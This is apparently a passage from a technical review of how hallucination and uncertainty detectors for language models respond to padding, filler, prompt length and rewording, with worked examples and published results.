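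A detector that reads one token avoids this averaging but depends on where that token is. If a user adds "Thanks, and enjoy the weekend" after the question, the last word of the prompt becomes "weekend", and the model uses its hidden state to help predict what follows that remark. In a chat model, the prompt still ends with the same marker, but the marker is now later in the text and farther from the question. If the filler comes before the question, the last token moves from, say, position 20 to position 200, and hidden states can encode position.

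Attention can also dilute information inside the model. In its weighted average, a token with attention score s gets a share of the weight proportional to e^s. Suppose the 20 question tokens have a score of 2 and the 180 filler tokens a score of 0. The question's share of the weight is

20e² / (20e² + 180) = 0.45

Without filler, it would be 1. But a model can learn to distinguish relevant tokens more sharply. If the question tokens had a score of 5, they would keep 94% of the weight with 180 filler tokens and 62% with 1,800. Unlike a plain average, attention can therefore resist filler, although very long filler may still weaken it.

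Filler after a question cannot change the hidden states of the question's tokens, but filler before it can. Pooling only the question's tokens would remove the dilution in both cases, but filler before the question could still change the score.

### Counting before the answer

*U-Space* reports a controlled experiment on filler, using 24 short factual questions and the model Gemma 4. The researchers put the filler in the model's reasoning trace, the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. For a question such as "What color is snow?", they first left the reasoning empty and recorded the answer, "white". They then filled the reasoning with increasingly long counting sequences ("1, 2, 3, …"), up to 20,000 tokens, followed by the same answer. At every length, they checked that this answer was still the model's most probable one.

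Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose steadily, because each number in the sequence contributed a small positive amount. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the low uncertainty of the number sequence, which is easy to predict. Suppose, as an invented example, that the answer has three tokens with an uncertainty of 0.5 each, and every filler token has an uncertainty of 0.01. Each filler token then raises the sum by 0.01 and moves the average from 0.5 closer to 0.01.

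| Filler tokens | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 201.5 | 0.010 |

The answer and its probability are the same in every row, but the model's measured uncertainty rises by a factor of 134 if we use the total and falls by a factor of about 50 if we use the average.

The researchers' own hidden-state reading measures how the hidden state at a single marker, placed at the end of the reasoning, aligns with directions for four kinds of uncertainty. As the counting grew longer, this reading changed modestly and then levelled off.

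That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reading could not have grown without limit. The formula keeps it between about 0.6 and 2.6 for any text. The researchers also standardised the plotted scores separately for each question, so the plot can't show whether the shift was small compared with the usual difference in score between right and wrong answers.

The complete *U-Space* score has a further problem because it multiplies the reading by the average uncertainty of the reasoning tokens. The experiment tested only the reading. In the invented example, the average falls about fiftyfold and the reading can change at most fourfold, so the complete score would fall sharply even though the answer stayed the same.

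Comparing natural reasoning traces of similar length would not reveal this weakness, because a score can depend little on the length of ordinary reasoning and still be easy to distort with filler. Across the paper's four benchmarks, the median trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, which helps methods that add up uncertainty over tokens. TokUR, one such method, lost 9.4 AUROC points when the researchers compared only traces of similar length. Average token uncertainty lost just 1.5 points, even though the counting experiment diluted it heavily.

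These results don't carry over directly to padded prompts. Many output-based scores cover only the tokens the model generates, so a paragraph added before the question could affect them only by changing the model's predictions. Padding does change the input to a probe on the prompt's hidden states, while counting in the reasoning can't, because it happens after those states are computed.

### Irrelevant text before a statement

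Few researchers have tested how a hidden-state uncertainty probe responds to irrelevant text placed before a question. Tamoyan and colleagues did so by adding one sentence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed experiment, but with probes that detect truth rather than uncertainty.

Researchers showed Llama-2-7B a school science question followed by a statement that an answer to it was correct or incorrect. A probe read the hidden states at the end of that statement. In one version, relevant facts came first, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" for a question about when New York has its shortest days. In other versions, the researchers replaced these facts with unrelated ones or with random characters. They divided the change in the probe's score caused by the irrelevant text by the change caused by the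 relevant facts. A result of 0 means the irrelevant text had no effect, and 1 means it moved the score as much as the relevant facts did.

| What produced the score | Random characters | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained without added facts | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained with relevant facts | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect" | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A string of random characters therefore moved the first probe's score about as much as useful evidence did. These changes may have gone in different directions, so they could partly cancel out in an average over many statements. The irrelevant text also changed the model's own output about as much as relevant facts did, which suggests that it affected the model's processing and not just the probe.

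Training with relevant facts roughly halved the ratio for random characters, but this overstates the improvement. Relevant facts moved the average score by about 0.27 for the probe trained without them and about 0.41 for the probe trained with them. Multiplying these shifts by the ratios for unrelated facts gives an estimated shift from unrelated facts of about 0.24 for both probes. The estimate is rough because the published ratios are averages over many statements, but it suggests that the second probe mainly learned to respond more strongly to relevant facts. Its training included no irrelevant facts, so it had no examples of text to ignore.

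Schouten and colleagues found similar ratios with descriptions of pictures, but the added text in that test was sometimes relevant. If a prompt says that a picture shows a man on a bicycle, the statement "the children are wet" becomes less likely for the same picture. The science questions avoid this problem, and random characters are clearly irrelevant in both tests.

As with typos, filler that confuses the model should change an uncertainty probe's score but not a truth probe's. A direct test of an uncertainty probe would put irrelevant passages of several lengths before ordinary questions, grade the model's new answers, and compare changes in accuracy with changes in the score.

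### Long passages

Detectors that check an answer against a document take even longer inputs. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard, a detector that requires no training. It stores the last-token hidden states of 100 examples, half with answers that a passage supports and half with unsupported answers. For a new input, it finds the 13 most similar examples at each of nine layers and classifies the input by a vote of their labels.

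The test used HaluBench, in which each input contains a passage, a question and a proposed answer, in that order. The positive class is "unsupported". The table gives AUROC averaged over two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B.

| Length of the input | Short stored examples | Best result with longer examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.994 | – |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.710 | 0.853 |
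| More than 1,000 tokens | 0.556 | 0.607 |

The detector was almost perfect on short inputs and close to guessing on the longest. Mixing short and long examples helped most on medium inputs. On the longest inputs, a separate set of long examples helped most, but it raised the score only from 0.556 to 0.607, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Reading the hidden state every 256 tokens brought the score back down to 0.562. The proposed answer comes at the end of the input, so the earlier hidden states come before the text the detector has to check.

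Ronchetti attributes much of the decline to length, arguing that hidden states drift as inputs grow and that one vector can't hold enough detail about a long passage. The similarity figures only partly support the drift explanation. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average similarity between the stored supported examples and new ones was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. If length alone caused the drift, the long inputs should have been the least similar.

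The stored examples differed in source as well as length. The short ones all came from HaluEval, while the long ones came from PubMedQA and RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's simple comparison of words had already reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so the near-perfect result on short inputs may be largely due to the wording of the answers. On medium inputs, using only the long examples lowered the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.649, while using the mixture raised it to 0.853, which also suggests that matching length is not enough.

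Long passages are also harder to check. A model with about 4 billion parameters may fail to find one contradictory figure among several thousand words. Its hidden states would then contain no clear sign of the error, and a poor score would reflect the model's failure more than a fault in the detector. The audit does not report how well the two models themselves could judge the answers.

The crude method may also matter, since it uses only 100 stored examples. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes can perform well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, even where they transfer badly to another kind. In those cases, the information about correctness was still present, but its relation to the hidden states had changed. The worst transfer in that study involved long answers rather than long passages, so the study only indirectly supports retraining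 here.

A researcher could separate length from difficulty by adding unrelated paragraphs to the passages in short HaluBench inputs until each input exceeds 1,000 tokens, leaving the question, proposed answer and evidence unchanged. The researcher would also ask the model whether the passage supports the answer. If the model still judged correctly but the detector failed, the added length would have harmed the detector. If the model also began to fail, the padding would have made the task harder.

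## Designing a detector that ignores surface changes

A good uncertainty detector gives two prompts the same score when the difference between them does not affect whether the model answers correctly. It also gives higher scores to questions the model gets right than to questions it gets wrong. Write s(x) for the score of a prompt x, and T for a behaviour-preserving change such as adding a greeting. The first half of the goal is

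s(T(x)) = s(x)

A detector that gives every prompt a score of 0.6 ignores surface changes completely. If the model is right 60% of the time, that detector is also perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The scale of the scores can also make a detector look more stable than it is. Dividing all of a probe's weights by ten makes padding move its sum only a tenth as far, but it also brings right and wrong answers ten times closer together. A fairer measure is

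average change in the sum after harmless edits / average gap between right and wrong answers

In the earlier example with knowledge and brevity, padding changed the sum by 2 and the gap was 5, so the ratio is 0.4 regardless of scale.

The condition assumes that the system always takes the model's most probable answer instead of sampling.

### New datasets and new wording

Researchers who try to make probes more robust usually test them on a new dataset, which doesn't show whether rewording a question changes its score. Suppose a detector adds a fixed amount to the score whenever a prompt is laid out like a benchmark question. Every benchmark question gets the same increase, so the detector ranks answers just as well on a new benchmark. The same question typed casually gets a lower score.

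A detector that measures only how familiar a subject is would be stable under rewording, but it couldn't rank the answers in a dataset whose subjects are all equally familiar.

None of the studies below tests whether a detector's score stays the same when someone rewords a question naturally and the model's answer doesn't change. They test other kinds of change, and only some of their results apply to natural rewording.

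### Which layer and which tokens

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (also titled *Hidden Failures in Robustness*) compares more than 2,000 probes. The researchers usually trained each probe on 1,800 examples, and they made the test data progressively less like the training data. They scored the probes by prediction–rejection ratio. This metric involves discarding a model's answers one at a time, the most uncertain first, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A detector scores 1 if it does as well as discarding the worst answers first, 0 if it does no better than discarding at random, and below 0 if it does worse than random.

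The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are versions of Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network. The answer probability, which needs no training, is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer.

| Training data | Middle layer, short answers | Last layer, short answers | Answer probability, short answers | Middle layer, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
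| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat the answer probability only when it had trained on the same dataset. The choice of layer changed the score by 0.09 in the first row and by 0.49 in the fourth. The second figure is noisy. On SciQ, one of the test datasets, the last-layer probe scored −0.33 with one random starting point but averaged −0.02 over five. The middle-layer probe still did much better on SciQ, averaging 0.29.

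The researchers also varied which tokens the probe reads. These results are averages over two models and three datasets. The last column combines training on many other datasets with training on a different task.

| Hidden states used | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| A random token of the answer | 0.42 | 0.22 |
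| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Average over the prompt's tokens | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last token of the answer seems to work as well as the average over the answer on familiar data, but it works no better than a randomly chosen token on unfamiliar data. Averaging over the prompt works poorly everywhere, perhaps because uninformative tokens dilute the useful ones.

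Averaging the hidden states over only the answer's tokens excludes padding in the prompt, though that padding can still affect the answer's hidden states. Filler in a chatty answer could also dilute the average.

The near-zero results on long answers are partly due to how the answers were marked. The researchers usually used AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a text agrees with a reference. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, a probe trained on other datasets scored 0.04 with those marks. With marks from a language model, it scored 0.32, almost as high as a probe trained on PubMedQA itself (0.36). Better marking didn't help on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the scores were −0.03 and −0.07.

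### Backing off to the answer probability

The probe works best on familiar data, and the answer probability stays reliable on unfamiliar data, so the same researchers combined the two in a four-step method called Hybrid Back-Off.

1. Measure how far the new hidden state h lies from the training examples. The method uses the Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ is the training average and Σ the training covariance. A given step counts for more in a direction along which the training examples vary little.
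2. Find the rank of this distance among the N training distances and divide it by N + 1. The result, R, is near 0 for a typical input and near 1 for an unusual one.
3. Give the answer probability a weight of R + 0.5, or 1 if R is above 0.5. The probe gets the remaining weight.
4. Replace both uncertainty scores with their ranks within the test set, and take the weighted average.

With R = 0.2, for example, the answer probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe gets 0.3. Once R reaches 0.5, the probe gets no weight. If new inputs were just like the training examples, about half would have an R above 0.5, and the probe's average weight would be only 0.125.

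For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on many other datasets. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as the answer probability alone, so much of its robustness comes from not using the probe. On long answers, the answer probability is no better than chance, and relying on it does harm. On familiar data, the combination scored 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma-2-9B, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 for both.

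The researchers tested the method on new datasets and tasks, but not on new wording. Its advantage for surface changes is that a trace of length or layout in the hidden states can't affect the answer probability unless it also changes the model's predictions. But the switch depends on the hidden state. Suppose the probe gives an uncertainty rank of 0.9 and the answer probability gives 0.4. With R = 0, the combined score is 0.65. If padding raises R above 0.5, the combined score drops to 0.40, even if neither of the two scores has changed.

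### Compact features

A probe that reads thousands of numbers has many chances to learn patterns specific to its training data, so a probe that reads fewer might transfer better. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Signals to Transfer* with 19 kinds of probe input, five language models and seven datasets, which included short factual, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

When Srey and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, a linear probe on raw hidden states or attention was hard to beat, and it needed only about 128 to 256 labelled examples to reach a useful level. Much of this advantage disappeared when they tested on a different dataset. Detectors using some compact inputs kept more of their accuracy, including the model's ten highest next-token probabilities and a measure of dispersion that the paper calls Internal Variance. The researchers suggest that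 raw hidden states and attention carry biases specific to each task.

However, compact inputs don't always make a detector more robust. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, probes trained on token probabilities did worse than probes trained on middle-layer hidden states when the training data came from a different task. The tasks were question answering and document summarisation, which differ more than two kinds of short question do. This may explain why the results disagree.

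The two studies' results also conflict on how flexible a probe should be. Srey and colleagues found that neural networks usually transferred worse than linear probes. The other study found that linear probes could be much less robust, depending on how they were trained. Bhandari's group also found that a small neural network outperformed linear probes on unfamiliar questions. For now, changing which layer and tokens the probe reads seems a safer way to improve a detector than changing the type of probe.

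Srey and colleagues varied the prompt in one experiment, asking two models to answer multiple-choice questions directly, with a one-sentence explanation, or with long reasoning. Asking for reasoning did not make the answers less accurate, but probes were generally weakest with the one-sentence explanation. This shows that a prompt can weaken a probe without making the model less accurate. It is not a test of harmless rewording, because the instruction also changes the model's response.

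### Adding output probabilities to hidden states

A detector can use output probabilities alongside hidden states. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) added four or five features based on these probabilities to the 4,096 numbers of a middle-layer hidden state. For multiple-choice questions, the features were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. For short answers, they were the average and maximum surprise and entropy of the answer's tokens. They call these features data-agnostic because they mean roughly the same thing on any dataset. Their probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

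They trained on one or two datasets and tested on another, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose in 33 of 36 tests. Some gains were large. A Llama probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, went from 60% to 71% accuracy.

All three exceptions involved SWAG, a set of questions about how an everyday scene continues. For Llama, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 50.8% when the researchers trained on RACE, a collection of reading exams, and tested on SWAG. For Mistral, it fell by one point when they trained on RACE and MMLU together and tested on SWAG. The third exception was a tie.

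Ha and Vo think the main problem is that the forest sometimes gives the added features too little weight. They saw this most clearly in the Llama forest trained on SWAG. But accuracy fell only when SWAG was the test set, and the forests trained on RACE or MMLU relied heavily on the added features, so underweighting can't easily explain their failures on SWAG. The option probabilities may predict correctness less well on that dataset.

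The tie came from a Llama forest trained on SWAG and tested on about 2,000 MMLU questions. Adding the features corrected 425 of the forest's wrong decisions and made 425 correct ones wrong.

Ha and Vo varied the dataset and the task but not the wording. Output probabilities should stay stable under formatting changes that don't affect the model's predictions. They are less reliable when an irrelevant detail lowers the probability of an answer the model still gives, as the laboratory's floor area did in the kinetic-energy problem.

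### Training a probe on perturbed inputs

The most direct way to teach a probe to ignore surface changes is to include them in its training. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbed inputs for a different purpose. It treats facts the model knows well as stable points, like a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl. The probe, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov's theory of stability, is meant to be most confident at such a point and less confident the further a perturbation moves the hidden state away from it.

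The probe receives hidden states h from three layers, plus a number δ for the size of the perturbation:

δ = 1 − cos(h, h_δ)

Here h_δ is the hidden state after the perturbation. The researchers swap words for others of the same part of speech, insert random tokens, rearrange sentences, and add random noise to the hidden states.

Training has two stages. In the first, the probe learns to predict correctness from unperturbed inputs, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the second, the researchers gradually add another term with weight λ:

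L = L_BCE + λ · average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

V is the probe's confidence. The derivative ∂V/∂δ is positive when confidence rises as the perturbation grows, so the new term penalises rising confidence but not falling confidence.

A harmless rewording should leave the score alone, and nothing in this loss asks for that. A loss that matched the goal would penalise movement in either direction, for example with

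average of (V(h_T) − V(h))²

where h_T is the hidden state after an edit that leaves the model's chance of being right unchanged. A constant score would reduce this term to zero, so training would still need the cross-entropy term to separate right answers from wrong ones.

In practice, the required fall in confidence may be small. For Qwen-3-4B, average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.50 as δ rose from 0 to 1. A paraphrase whose hidden state has a similarity of 0.98 to the original's has a δ of 0.02. If confidence fell linearly with δ, this paraphrase would lower it by only 0.006.

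Even that figure assumes the detector is given δ. When someone sends a single question, there is no original version to compare it with, so the detector has to treat δ as 0. The probe may have learned to lower its confidence in response to δ itself, in which case the smooth decline is little evidence of how it would score a reworded question without δ.

Luan and colleagues compared their probe with an ordinary one on four language models and four datasets. They scored each probe by the area under its precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. Their probe scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and its average gain across all 16 was 2.3 points. Most of the improvement was on TriviaQA, where the gain averaged 5.5 points.

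It's unclear how much the perturbations contributed. When the researchers left out the perturbed data, the TriviaQA results fell by 4.1 points for one model and 0.7 for another, and rose slightly for the other two. Using one layer instead of several lowered results by 1.9 to 5.8 points.

The method also loses accuracy on new datasets. After training on TriviaQA, the probe scored 5 to 21 points lower on two other datasets than a version trained on the dataset being tested. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA, so it can't show whether the stability term reduced the drop.

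### Using the change as evidence

Instability can be a sign of a wrong answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong answers were more sensitive than right ones to noise in a model's middle layers. It also finds that, just before the output, the hidden states of wrong answers are closer to the boundary where the model would predict something else.

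A detector could perturb each question it receives, measure how much the hidden states move, and use that amount as an input. Its score would still be stable across different wordings of a question if the hidden states moved by a similar amount for each wording.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a detector designed to ignore surface changes. One of their questions is which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chooses Clapton. The researchers argue that the model links Clapton so strongly with the record label that this link outweighs the rest of the question.

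The detector splits the prompt into two-word pieces and replaces the input embeddings of each piece in turn with an average embedding. It records how far each replacement shifts the model's preference between the two answers. It then deletes the most influential piece and repeats the process on the shortened prompt. If a misleading phrase caused the error, deleting it should shift the model towards the right answer.

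An experiment on 91 wrong answers supports this idea. The model gave the right answer in 38% of new samples from the original prompts. Blanking out the phrase that favoured the wrong answer raised this to 52%, and blanking out the phrase that favoured the right answer lowered it to 15%.

Tong and colleagues tested how much the hidden-state changes help by comparing a classifier that received only the ordinary hidden states with one that also received the changes. They trained both on ScientistQA, a set of questions in which the model must choose between two scientists. The new subjects in the table are athletes, musicians and buildings. All figures are AUROC.

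| Model | ScientistQA, hidden states only | ScientistQA, with changes | New subjects, hidden states only | New subjects, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.896 |
| Mistral | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.695 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.627 | 0.829 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.863 | 0.725 | 0.852 |

The changes added 0.042 on average for familiar subjects and 0.127 for new ones. (The paper prints 0.091 for the first figure, but that is Qwen's gain, not the average.)

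Subtraction may explain why the changes transfer so well. Suppose a new subject, or a block of padding, adds the same vector c to the hidden state h of the original prompt and to the hidden state h_k of the version with a piece blanked out. The difference is then

(h + c) − (h_k + c) = h − h_k

and c disappears. Padding that affected the two versions differently would leave a trace.

Tong and colleagues did not test padding or paraphrases. Their edits change the question's meaning by removing information, and their questions about new subjects were built the same way as the old ones. The full detector did worse with a bigger change of format, averaging an AUROC of 0.72 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset.

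The method also needs a second candidate answer. Without one, the AUROC for Qwen on DROP fell from 0.907 to 0.728. In the trivia test, one of the two candidates was always right, an advantage that a detector in everyday use would not have. The full procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it runs about 74 altered prompts for each question. The method was weaker on GSM8K, at 0.74 to 0.76, perhaps because errors in long calculations rarely come from a single phrase.

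### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Some detectors compute a geometric quantity from the hidden states instead of training a probe. The hidden score, for example, measures how widely the hidden states of a text's tokens are spread. Such quantities vary with the kind of question, and that variation can hide the difference between right and wrong answers.

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three of these quantities on Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote the answers themselves, in a fixed form such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Other questions were about the year of a historical event or the number of times a word appears in a list.

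The hidden score detected large errors in multiplication with an AUROC of 0.92. When the researchers combined the three kinds of question, it fell to 0.57. To fix this, they compared each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and computed the quantity f for each copy. The normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over the six altered copies. Yeats and colleagues illustrate the idea with "What is 4 x 3?". If the answer is 12, its hidden score should be lower than those of nearby wrong answers such as 13 and 9. If the answer is 11, it should not stand out in this way.

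The invented numbers below show the effect.

| Answer | f | μ | σ | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Wrong product | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right year | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Wrong year | 7.6 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The wrong product has a lower raw uncertainty score than the right year, so it looks more reliable. After normalisation, both right answers score well below both wrong ones.

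In the experiment, normalisation raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from about 0.55 to 0.96 for two of the quantities and to 0.89 for the third. These figures are for the best layer, which the researchers appear to have chosen using the same data, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The formula would also cancel some effects of wording. If padding changes f to af + b for the original answer and for all six copies, with a positive, then

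((af + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (f − μ) / σ

Yeats and colleagues changed only the number in the answer and the kind of question, so it is still unknown whether padding acts this evenly.

Extending the method to answers that aren't numbers would take more work. A number has obvious neighbours, and they include the right answer when the model's answer is off by one. For "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", someone would have to choose the alternative countries. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to those countries would be a natural baseline, because it uses the same alternatives without reading the hidden states.

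### Subtracting the effect of length

If a score rises or falls steadily with length, a researcher can fit that trend and subtract it. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) did this for scores based on a model's output probabilities. As in the counting experiment, summed scores rose with answer length, and averaged scores tended to fall.

For an answer y with length |y| and uncertainty u(y), the first step is to fit a straight line:

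û(y) = α|y| + β

The corrected score, u(y) − û(y), measures how uncertain an answer is compared with other answers of the same length. Suppose α is 0.02 and β is 1. A 100-token answer has an expected uncertainty of 3.0, so a raw score of 3.5 becomes 0.5. A 20-token answer has an expected uncertainty of 1.4, so a raw score of 1.9 also becomes 0.5.

That is enough for translation, where quality hardly depended on length. On GSM8K, longer solutions were less often right, and removing the whole trend would throw away a useful warning. The researchers therefore fit a second line, q̂(y) = δ|y| + γ, that predicts quality from length (this δ is a slope, not a perturbation size). The full correction is

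u(y) − û(y) − q̂(y)

Subtracting expected quality makes answers look more uncertain again if they are of a length at which errors are common. As written, the formula depends on the units of u, because measuring u in bits instead of nats would rescale the first two terms but not the third.

Vashurin and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved the ranking of answers in translation, summarisation and school mathematics. They tested natural differences in output length, but did not use padded prompts or probes on hidden states.

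Applying the same idea to a probe and prompt length would not always help. Let s be the probe's estimate that the answer is right, ŝ the average estimate for prompts of that length, and q̂ the average accuracy at that length. With the full correction, the estimate becomes s − ŝ + q̂. If the probe is already well calibrated at every length, ŝ equals q̂, so the correction changes nothing and any error that padding causes remains.

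Correcting a probe's score for length can make it more sensitive to padding if the correction uses only the trend across ordinary questions. Suppose the score falls by 0.002 per token across ordinary questions, because longer ones are harder, but by only 0.0005 per token of padding. Adding 180 tokens of padding lowers a question's score by 0.09. The correction then adds 0.36 for the extra length, so the padded question scores 0.27 higher than the original. Fitting the slope to padded and unpadded copies of the same questions would avoid this error, but the correction would suit only that kind of padding.

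### Removing a direction from the hidden states

A researcher can also remove length before the probe reads the hidden state. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction in which hidden states move as prompts get longer. Projection removes it:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The new vector has no component along v, because v·h' = v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0. If padding moves the hidden state only along v, it can no longer affect the score of any probe that reads h'.

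For a linear probe with weights w, the sum becomes

w·h' = w·h − (v·h)(w·v) = (w − (w·v)v)·h

Projecting v out of the hidden states therefore has the same effect as removing v's component from the probe's weights, w. If w is already at right angles to v, the projection doesn't change the probe's output.

Projecting out v weakens the detector when v overlaps with the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the averages of the two groups are 2 units apart, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the cosine between v and the line joining the averages is ρ. After projection, the averages are 2√(1 − ρ²) apart, and the best possible AUROC for a linear probe is Φ(√2 · √(1 − ρ²)).

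| Cosine ρ | Best AUROC after projection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | 0.890 |
| 0.8 | 0.802 |
| 0.95 | 0.671 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

Removing the length direction from the hidden states loses little information about correctness if it overlaps moderately with the correctness direction, but a large overlap removes most of that information, and retraining cannot recover it. The two probably overlap more than random directions do, since longer questions are often harder. This overlap may partly explain why AUROC dropped when *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* subtracted the effect of prompt length.

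How the researcher finds v matters a great deal. An obvious method is to subtract the average hidden state of short questions from that of long ones. Take the earlier set of invented questions, in which the model answers 77% of short questions and 41% of long ones correctly. Suppose known questions sit at 1 and unknown ones at −1 along a knowledge direction k, where "known" here simply means answered correctly. The average position is then 0.54 for short questions and −0.18 for long ones. If length itself adds 1 unit along a separate direction ℓ, at right angles to k, the difference between the two averages is ℓ − 0.72k. Scaled to length 1, it is

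v = 0.81ℓ − 0.58k

Removing v takes out part of the knowledge direction and can also make a probe that ignored length sensitive to padding. Before the projection, a probe with w = k ignores length. Afterwards, its weights are w − (w·v)v = 0.66k + 0.47ℓ, so padding that moves a hidden state by 1 unit along ℓ raises the sum by 0.47. By comparison, the sums for known and unknown questions of the same length are only 1.32 apart.

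Padded copies avoid the problem in this example. The researcher pads each question, checks that the model's chance of being right hasn't changed, and averages the differences between the padded and original hidden states. The result is ℓ alone, so removing it leaves the knowledge direction intact. Training a probe to detect length and using its weights as v is riskier, because Kumar and colleagues proved that such a probe can also rely on features that only correlate with the one it should detect.

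Projecting out a single direction may not remove all information about prompt length. Gurnee's group found that a model represented the number of characters in a line of text mostly in six dimensions, so removing prompt length could also require projecting out several directions. Each additional direction raises the risk of removing information about what the model knows. Different kinds of padding may also shift the hidden states differently, so a direction learned from legal disclaimers would need a separate test on friendly greetings.
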